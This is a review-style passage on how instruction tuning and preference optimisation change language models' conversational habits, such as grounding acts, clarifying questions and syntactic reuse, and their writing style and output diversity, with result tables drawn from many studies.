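Tests of implied meaning mostly score one reply at a time, whereas a conversation develops over many turns. Training on chats could change how a model takes part in a conversation for two reasons. The model learns to predict what people say next, and it learns to produce replies that raters prefer. These can conflict, because people in real conversations hesitate, answer in fragments and ask what the other person meant, and a rater may mark a reply down for any of these. To separate the two effects, researchers need models trained only on conversations, or checkpoints from before and after preference optimisation.

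### Models that learned only from conversations

BlenderBot, which Facebook released in 2020, is the best-known early case. Its developers trained it on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on four much smaller sets of conversations between crowdworkers. In one set the crowdworkers played invented characters, in another they talked about emotional experiences, in the third they discussed topics with Wikipedia text at hand, and the fourth mixed all three. The data contained no instructions, and the training used no rankings of replies. But the developers picked the four sets to make the chatbot engaging, knowledgeable and sympathetic, so the choice of data already favoured replies that users like. BlenderBot scored near chance on yes/no implicatures, though a fixed preference for one answer could explain that.

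Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model only on dialogue. BabyLM is a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. The researchers took 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of children talking with adults, and split them into groups of three consecutive turns. In one group, a child says "all gone", the mother asks "where's the kitty?" and the child says "all gone" again. The model went through the data ten times.

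To test conversation, they paired an adult's turn $c$ with the child's real reply $r$ and with a random reply $r'$ of the same length from elsewhere in the transcripts. The model is right if

$$\log p(r \mid c) > \log p(r' \mid c).$$

They left out replies that repeat the adult's words, so a model can't succeed by matching words. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the dialogue model, for versions of it with further training, and for a baseline model from the competition's organisers. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP, but it uses only words found in speech to children.

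| Test | Baseline | Dialogue only | DPO, real replies | DPO, generated replies | PPO, four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 72.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.1–56.4 |
| Zorro | 77.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 62.5–65.2 |
| Real words against invented ones | 57.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 39.7–40.8 |
| Real replies against random ones | 58.1 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 60.6–63.7 |

Training only on dialogue made the model better at recognising a fitting reply but much worse at grammar. The baseline was trained on a mixture of texts, and possibly on more text overall, since the competition allows up to 100 million words in its category. But the dialogue model also scored lower on BLiMP than other entries limited to 10 million words, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference. Speech to children contains many fragments and few of the complex sentences that BLiMP tests.

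DPO with real replies improved the dialogue score by four points. Its 18,000 training pairs had the same design as the test pairs, so the gain mainly shows that practice helped. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF, lowered the score with all four rewards: a reply's word overlap with one written by a Llama model, its similarity in meaning to that reply, a rating by an OLMo model, and the reply's probability under the Llama model.

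The training data may explain DPO's success more simply than the algorithm does. Only the successful DPO version learned from what children really said. The other five versions relied on a language model to determine what counted as a good reply, including the second DPO version, which barely improved. Testing PPO with a reward for resembling real replies would show whether the algorithm matters. The researchers also didn't search for good training settings, and some PPO runs were unstable.

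A random reply is usually off topic, so this test measures little more than relevance. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test from child psychology. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", a cooperative speaker says "With milk" and an uncooperative one says "In a cup". Small models trained on 10 million words of mixed text favoured the cooperative reply 50–65% of the time, compared with 79% for OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The dialogue-only model hasn't been tested this way. Doing so would show whether it has learned more about conversation than how to stay on topic.

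So far, the benefits of dialogue data look narrow. Small dialogue-trained models did well on one test of discourse-sensitive agreement but not on the other two. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on dialogue produced signals such as "uh-huh" and "um" more often and in greater variety, which brought their output closer to human talk.

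### Learning the user's side

Ordinary tuning teaches a model only the assistant's side of a chat log. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama models to produce the human turns, using about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a tuned one. They suggest that a base model is neutral between the two roles, while assistant training moves it away from the way users write.

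One of their results seems to contradict this. They tested versions of Llama-3 8B on user turns from a separate collection, with a short summary of the user's goal in the prompt. Perplexity was 41 for the base model, 36 for the ordinary tuned version, and 7 for the version trained on user turns, so the ordinary tuned version predicted users slightly better than the base model did. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, however, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) report that the base models in seven matched pairs predicted human turns better.

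Formatting may explain the conflict. Kang and colleagues gave the base models each dialogue as ordinary text. In the tests by Naous and colleagues, base Llama-3 8B had a perplexity of 98 on chat logs without a summary, while a 1-billion-parameter base Llama had 38. A larger model should normally have lower perplexity, so something about the input probably made the 8B model's predictions worse.

Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn by its function, such as giving information or making a request, in conversations about bookings where models played the customer. They compared sequences of three functions with those of real customers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The tuned model diverged more from real customers than the base did in Mistral Small 24B (0.346 against 0.330) and Qwen3 14B (0.389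 against 0.331), but slightly less in Qwen2.5 14B (0.321 against 0.325). For single turns, tuned Qwen2.5 was clearly closer to people than its base. These figures only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that base models reflect human conversational behaviour better.

Their second test shows a clearer difference. A speaker planning a day out has a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks," and the base model answered similarly. The tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, people and base models expressed about one wish per turn, while tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6. Only the tuned models were explicitly instructed to simulate a user, which may have led them to treat the list as a task to complete. Still, assistant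 training rewards giving all the relevant information at once, and here that made the model poor at imitating someone who wants help.

### Common ground and grounding acts

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the people in a conversation share and can rely on. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues described how speakers build it up step by step, checking that they have understood each other before going on. Researchers call the moves they use grounding acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured three of them:

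- **Clarification** checks the meaning of something already said, as in "Oh, like a head girl?"
- **Acknowledgement** signals understanding, as in "I see".
- **Follow-up** asks for more, as in "Are you happy about the new position?"

They used 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then sorted the human and generated messages into the three acts or none. When given examples in its prompt, GPT-4 matched the researchers' own labels well, with an average F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act.

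| Act | Support: people | GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | GPT-3.5 | Appeals: people | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. When a help-seeker described a conflict with friends, GPT-3.5 wrote "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and went on to give advice, so the message didn't count. The gap in acknowledgements may therefore reflect the model's failure to stop after a few words more than a failure to show understanding. Questions are better evidence. The gap in questions is large in two of the collections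 but almost absent for follow-up questions in lessons.

A model could ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments, so Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used an act at the same points as the human, as well as how often it used the act. For comparison, they had pairs of therapists write the next message in 50 of the support conversations.

### Which stage of tuning widens the gap

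To find the cause, they compared Llama 7B checkpoints on the support conversations. The model's preference data came from real people. Each table cell gives the percentage of messages with the act, followed by kappa.

| Act | People | Base | Instruction-tuned | Then DPO | Then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 / 0.36 | 15.6 / 0.18 | 15.2 / 0.19 | 11.2 / 0.12 | 12.1 / 0.13 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 0.30 | 15.3 / 0.23 | 16.7 / 0.29 | 16.1 / 0.18 | 14.1 / 0.20 |
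| Clarification | 3.1 / 0.48 | 3.0 / 0.14 | 2.2 / 0.14 | 2.1 / 0.05 | 2.6 / 0.07 |

Instruction tuning did little harm and improved the placement of acknowledgements. Both preference optimisation methods lowered kappa for every act. Their effect on frequency was less consistent, and clarifications became slightly more common after PPO.

Before any tuning, the base model already asked far fewer follow-up questions than people. The gap was 12.3 points then and 16.7 points after DPO, so preference optimisation widened it but didn't create most of it, at least in this one model.

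A second experiment tracked Mistral 7B through ten checkpoints in each stage. Kappa showed no trend during instruction tuning but fell steadily during DPO, with correlations between training steps and kappa of −0.70 to −0.89. The researchers had started DPO from the checkpoint with the best kappa, so kappa would probably have fallen somewhat by chance, but that drop would have been immediate rather than gradual. The DPO model used two of the three acts more often, with acknowledgements rising from 12% to 19% of messages and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%, but it used them less often where a human had.

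### Do raters prefer an answer to a question?

The proposed explanation is that raters score complete answers higher than clarifying questions. Suppose 60% of people who ask about a football record mean the American game. An immediate answer about that game satisfies those 60%. Asking which game they mean could satisfy nearly everyone, but only after another turn, which the rater never sees.

Shaikh and colleagues found a sign of this in UltraFeedback, the preference data they used for Mistral. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. But UltraFeedback is synthetic, so the figures don't measure what human raters prefer. Llama did learn from human preferences, and its decline fits the explanation, but they didn't count questions in Llama's preference data.

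Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried a remedy based on the same idea. They taught three base models to ask clarifying questions about factual queries, many of them ambiguous, and then used DPO to improve the questions. All versions of a model learned from the same candidate questions, and only the labels changed. One set of labels came from an existing reward model trained on single-turn preferences. Another came from simulating the next two turns, in which users who meant different things by the query answered the question and the system replied. The best question was the one that led the most users to the answer they wanted. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the final answers match the ones users wanted.

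| Base model | Before DPO | Single-turn labels | Labels from later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead clearly produced more useful labels. But every candidate was a question, so the experiment can't show that single-turn raters prefer answers over questions. Zhang and colleagues present that idea as speculation. A direct test would give all raters the same pairs, each with one question and one answer, and have some raters judge immediately and others after the exchange had finished.

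The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to be looking for. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. With Llama-2, F1 rose by 7.3 points on unambiguous queries and 6.6 on ambiguous ones, although only the ambiguous ones needed clarifying.

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) applies a similar principle to reasoning models, rewarding clarifying turns only when the final answer is correct.

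### Asking too little and asking too much

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) moved from simulated messages to real chat logs. They report that language models asked for clarification in 2% of turns and humans in 6%, but those humans were the users. In a collection where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. Unrequested detail is a better sign of a difference between human and model assistants. The models gave much more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, while people in the same role did so in 5%. The conversations covered different tasks, so even this comparison is rough.

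The same researchers built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests that each call for a clarifying question, a follow-up or just an answer. Tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer, but on 2% of those that needed a question or follow-up. The answer key is debatable because it comes from a model that predicts how the user will continue from the request alone, and its predictions are only modestly better than chance. According to the key, a model should respond to "What causes tailbone pain?" with a clarifying question, though a general answer would be useful. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when a prompt to ask or follow up was added to requests flagged by a predictor, but this was the same kind of predictor that produced the answer key.

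Newer results suggest that the difficulty is increasingly in knowing when to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying questions as rare in practice. But *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which subtracts a penalty for every extra turn, finds that K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user wanted but asked so many questions that its total reward was strongly negative. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) judges training methods by a similar standard, under which a model should ask only if the reply would change the result.

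Even a well-chosen question can make users check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half first answered two clarifying questions. Some recommendations broke a requirement the participants had in front of them, such as a limit on the deposit. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and more often accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged. This complicates the remedy of having raters judge a whole exchange, since real people might reward a question because it made them feel understood, even when the answer that followed was wrong.

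### Reusing the other speaker's sentence structures

Speakers also adapt to each other without noticing. After hearing "I gave you the book", someone is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measured this reuse of sentence structure in eight matched pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models had replaced one speaker's turns in 707 human conversations, which gave 1,901 replies per model to compare with what the person had said at the same point.

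A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules. "The reader reviewed the paper", for example, uses a rule that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Eberstadt recorded whether the reply reused each rule from the preceding human turn, then fitted a regression to the results. The coefficients below compare models with people on the log-odds scale, where 0 means equal reuse and 0.7 means about twice the odds of reuse.

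| Comparison with people | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Replies as written | −0.03 to 0.24 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Replies with the same number of different rules | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.08 to 0.53 |

Tuned models reused more of their partner's structures than people did in the replies as written, and tuning raised reuse in all eight pairs. However, base models showed the strongest reuse when the regression held the number of rules in the reply constant. These results can both be true because only the second controls for the number of rules.

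| | Base reply | Tuned reply |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules in the reply | 6 | 12 |
| Rules shared with the partner's turn | 3 | 4 |
| Share of the partner's rules reused | 15% | 20% |
| Share of the reply's rules also in the partner's turn | 50% | 33% |

The tuned reply repeats more of the partner's structures because it contains more structures of every kind. The base reply is shorter or simpler, but a larger share of it matches the partner's turn. In the real data, doubling the number of rules in a base model's reply roughly quadrupled the odds that it contained any given rule from the previous turn.

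A comparison with unrelated turns supports the same conclusion. Eberstadt also compared each reply with a human turn from a different conversation, where any overlap must be accidental. This accidental overlap was 0.74 higher for tuned models on the log-odds scale. Replacing the unrelated turn with the real one raised overlap by 1.18 for base models but only 0.87 for tuned ones. The tuned models' lead therefore shrinks to 0.74 + 0.87 − 1.18 = 0.43 on the real turn, and all of it comes from overlap they would also have had with unrelated turns.

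Which models look more human also depends on the measure. Base models are closer to people in total reuse, but tuned models are closer after adjusting for the amount of structure in the replies, and three of the tuned Gemma models are then indistinguishable from people. Total reuse better reflects what a user encounters in a conversation. The adjusted figure better reflects how strongly a reply depends on the previous turn, but it is only descriptive, because tuning itself changes how much a model writes.

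Neither figure isolates grammar, because a reply shares its topic and often its words with the previous turn, and this overlap can lead to similar structures. The models' replies were also limited to 40 tokens, while the human speakers had no such limit. Generating replies at several fixed lengths from both models in each pair would show how much the result depends on that limit.

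## Measuring writing style and variety

Researchers can count grammatical structures to describe how a model writes, as well as how it responds to a partner. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 features that vary between kinds of English text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and passives. A program parses a text, counts each feature and reports most results as rates per 1,000 words. Researchers then compare a model's rates with those of human texts of the same kind.

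Two of the features, present participial clauses and nominalisations, come up often in work on language models. In "Leaning on the counter, she read the letter", the words "Leaning on the counter" are a present participial clause. A nominalisation, like "destruction", is a noun made from a verb or adjective with an ending such as "-tion" or "-ment".

### What tuned models overuse

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text and compared each model's continuation with the author's next 500 words. Four of the models were two matched pairs from the Llama 3 family, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The analysis covers the 8,290 texts for which all six models produced usable continuations.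 The table gives the models' rates for some of the 66 features measured, as percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | Llama 8B: base | Tuned | Llama 70B: base | Tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 94 | 224 | 102 | 261 | 527 |
| Nominalisations | 88 | 145 | 91 | 151 | 214 |
| "Because" | 121 | 38 | 105 | 38 | 20 |
| Passives without "by" | 101 | 96 | 98 | 89 | 53 |
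| Contractions | 142 | 141 | 129 | 139 | 60 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 79 | 100 | 83 | 104 | 150 |

The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, but the highest figure comes from GPT-4o, which has no public base model. In the matched pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the rate from about the human level to two to three times that level. GPT-4o avoided the passive, but the tuned Llamas hardly did. The base Llamas already overused contractions.

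Tuning also brought some features closer to human rates, such as adjectives before a noun. Of the 66 features, the base 70B model was closer to human rates on 40 and the tuned model on 23, with three ties. Base models were closer overall in these two pairs, both from the same maker. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models used too many participial clauses and nominalisations in every kind of text it tested, except in stories by Qwen models.

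Word counts are easier to misread than grammatical rates. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, which is a real feature of its style. But the tuned 70B Llama used "continuation" 29 times as often as people did partly because it sometimes wrote that it was continuing the text. The base 8B Llama used "Deborah" 52 times as often, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times.

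### Telling sources apart

A classifier uses all the features at once to predict who wrote a text. Reinhart and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a simpler linear method that adds up weighted feature rates. The table shows how often each method correctly distinguished a model's texts from human ones. The last column shows how well the forests did on a new task, distinguishing real scientific abstracts from ones that GPT-3.5 had written from a title.

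| Model in training | Linear method | Random forest | Forest on GPT-3.5 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 98.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 70B tuned | 92.1% | 94.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 70B base | 75.6% | 93.0% | 51.2% |

The linear method can detect only whether a source uses a feature more or less often, and the base model's average rates were close to human ones. A random forest can also detect unusual combinations of features, or rates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its 93% accuracy shows that the base model's texts still differed from human texts in ways that don't appear in the averages. One such difference may be repetition, a known weakness of base models.

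The last column suggests that tuned models from different companies share some stylistic habits. A forest trained to detect tuned Llama also did better than chance on GPT-3.5, while one trained on base Llama did not.

### From features to dimensions

Many features rise and fall together. Stories tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. Biber used factor analysis to find such groups and derived six dimensions of style from them. One runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, and another from involved writing, such as chat, to dense informational writing. A text's score on a dimension is

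$$v = \sum_{j \in P} z_j - \sum_{j \in N} z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is how many standard deviations the rate of feature $j$ lies above a reference average. $P$ contains the features that become more common towards one end of the dimension, and $N$ those that become less common.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to rank 16 models in various settings. Each model continued the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English. For each dimension $d$, the benchmark takes the average difference between the author's continuation and the model's, $\overline{\Delta_d}$, and computes

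$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta_d}}{\mathrm{SE}_d}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}.$$

$\mathrm{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. Dividing by it accounts for how people's style also shifts within a text. A lower $B$ means a closer match.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human corpus. Its overall shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also came close. Most models made the texts more informational and more explicit about what they referred to.

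The averages hide differences between genres. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat mode with its completion mode, which continues text without a system prompt. On the first two dimensions, the shift came mainly from fiction, while news and academic writing stayed about the same. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its outputs for those texts scored nearly the same, however different the base model's continuations had been. The formula can also miss errors when opposite shifts in different genres cancel out.

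GPT-3.5's completion mode did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable token. Milička and colleagues report no systematic effect of temperature, because most models had similar profiles at both settings. Sharpening may explain this similarity, since a model that already gives one token most of the probability changes little when sampling stops. Completion mode isn't a pure base model, because OpenAI had applied RLHF to it too. Still, the drop at temperature 0 is a good reason to compare base and tuned models at temperature 1, or at several temperatures.

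The benchmark evaluates base models only in English, because neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech. Every model scored much worse in Czech, but the size of that gap is uncertain. The Czech version adds up eight dimensions instead of six, and the same shift gives different scores in corpora of different sizes, because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows.

### What a continuation task asks of a tuned model

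Both studies asked models to continue someone else's text, which is what base models learn to do in pretraining. A tuned model has to follow an instruction about the text and imitate a voice that isn't the assistant's. Without an instruction, the tuned models in the benchmark tended to answer questions in the text, summarise it or rate it. Milička and colleagues therefore told them to match the style and write at least 5,000 words, while Reinhart and colleagues asked for exactly 500. The base models got only the text. A length target could change the style, for example by encouraging padding.

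The system prompt can greatly change a model's style. When Milička and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's short system prompt with the long one from ChatGPT, its style shifted in every genre and the model fell to the bottom of the English ranking. With the long prompt, its profile was closer to those of newer OpenAI models than to its own under the short prompt. The weights were the same, so some of the stylistic distance between a tuned model and human writers depends on the role the prompt gives it.

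The continuation task probably exaggerates the effect of tuning, but it can't explain the whole effect. The classifier trained on tuned Llama's output still detected some of the scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote from titles rather than by continuing a text.

A fairer test would also give the tuned model the bare text, and would try starting its reply with the last sentence of the passage. The base model could get the same instruction as the tuned one. It would also help to have people continue strangers' texts, and to compare models with how closely those people match the originals rather than with a perfect match. Even a skilled human imitator would differ somewhat from the original author, who knows where the text is going and is writing in a familiar voice.

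### Average style and variety

A model can match people's average style and still write every text in the same way. For example, if three writers use 5, 15 and 25 nominalisations per 1,000 words and a model always uses 15, the averages are equal but only the writers' rates vary.

In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) used tuned Llama and Mistral models to write Wikipedia articles and news stories from their openings, and forum answers from the question alone. They then compared these with the human texts, looking separately at the average, the spread and the long tail of unusually complex cases. Across five measures of readability and sentence structure, Llama's averages were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the human ones, but its spread was narrower in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and text type. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether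 tuning caused the narrowing.

### Two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions written by language models. It analysed the sentences with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed grammar that linguists wrote for computers. The grammar identifies each construction in a sentence and assigns every word a lexical type, such as a verb that takes a "that" clause. Lexical variety in this study therefore means variety in the grammatical behaviour of words, not vocabulary size.

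They used two indices from ecology, where researchers use them to measure the diversity of species. If $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

$H$ is the Shannon index, and $D$, the Simpson index, is the probability that two constructions picked at random are of different kinds. Four constructions with equal shares give $H = 1.39$ and $D = 0.75$. If one has 85% and the others 5% each, $H$ falls to 0.59 and $D$ to 0.27. The Shannon index is more sensitive to rare constructions.

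People used the most varied constructions, followed by the 2023 models and then the 2025 models. But the 2023 models' lexical types were more varied than people's, so greater variety didn't always make a model more human-like. The models' sentences changed a lot between the two periods, while newspaper writing hardly changed.

| Writers | Average tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
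|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 and 2025 | 22 | 32–33% |
| 2023 models | 18–19 | 35–39% |
| 2025 models | 26–30 | 1–4% |

Gude and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to instruction tuning, but their design can't separate tuning from the model's generation.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 models | Tested | Not tested |
| 2025 models | Not tested | Tested |

The newer models also had different training data, often far more of it. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the first Llama models on at most 1.5 trillion. The prompts differed too. The older models continued from a headline and three words. The newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of several sentences, which may have discouraged fragments and very short sentences. Because newspaper writing was stable, a change in the human texts can't explain the loss, but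 these differences between the models could still have contributed. Testing the base versions of Qwen2.5 on the same headlines would fill one of the empty cells and show how much of the loss came with tuning.

### One family, stage by stage

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, avoid the confusion of generations by following OLMo 2 7B through its released stages. At each stage, the model wrote ten responses to every prompt. A separate base model, Qwen2.5 3B, then read the responses one after another. If they are all alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. The score is

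$$D = C \times a_{10}, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h}.$$

Here $a_{10}$ is the surprisal of the tenth response given the other nine, in bits per byte, averaged over different orders. The term $\bar h$ is the average surprisal per byte that Qwen assigns to each response on its own. The factor $C$ lowers the score of gibberish, which is hard to predict but not usefully varied. The table gives the average scores on general requests from AlpacaEval and on prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are.

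| Stage | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Variety fell at every stage. Instruction tuning accounts for about 76% of the total loss on the first set of prompts and 63% on the second. However, the base model received the prompt alone, while the later models received it in a chat template, so the first drop reflects both training and format. The base model's score was also almost the same for every prompt, perhaps because it often continued with loosely related text instead of answering. The later drops are smaller but easier to interpret, because all three tuned models used a template.

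The score also depends on which similarities Qwen can detect. In a test with artificial responses, scrambled texts of several kinds scored higher (0.29) than coherent ones (0.19), so $C$ doesn't always penalise incoherence enough. But two other measures of variety, one based on words and one on meaning, also showed the decline in OLMo 2.

The last stage may have a larger effect elsewhere. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems, where the reward favoured one dominant way of solving them. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) uses the same stage-by-stage design for fiction, because earlier work on creative writing usually compared a base model with only one tuned version.

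Further training can also make output more varied. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), supervised training on human-written teaching material lowered the similarity in meaning between a model's outputs by 20.6%, and DPO lowered it by 16.0%. But after DPO, only 76% of the mathematics problems written by Llama 3.1 8B were solvable. Among the acceptable outputs, the mix of teaching methods hardly changed. Studies of variety should therefore also report quality, since mistakes can make outputs differ.

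### Four em dashes

Many readers treat the em dash as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that models pick up a tendency to use it from text in Markdown, a simple formatting language that uses dashes and asterisks, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses that tendency. Among twelve tuned models asked to write essays, Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used the most, at 10.62 per 1,000 words. Eight human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

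The only comparison with a base model used Llama 3.1 8B. The base version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the tuned version produced none in 9,241. Freeburg takes this as confirmation that the tendency to use em dashes exists before tuning and that Meta's post-training removed it, but four dashes is a small count on which to base that conclusion.

The 95% confidence interval for the base model's rate runs from about 0.13 to 1.25. If both versions used dashes equally often, and each dash were independent, all four dashes would fall in the same version's essays about 13% of the time. But dashes aren't independent, because writers often use them in pairs and some essays suit them more than others. All four could have come from one essay. The main experiment makes the tuned model's zero more convincing, since the Llama models wrote about 40,000 words in it without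 an em dash. That experiment adds no evidence about the base model, whose rate is in any case near the bottom of the human range.

The comparison between companies doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, and em dash rates change quickly. GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, and Gruber (2026) quotes an August 2026 analysis in *The Economist* in which only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers. A study of tuning would need matched pairs and far more text. At the base model's rate, it would take about 200,000 words to collect 100 dashes, enough for a margin of error of about 20%.
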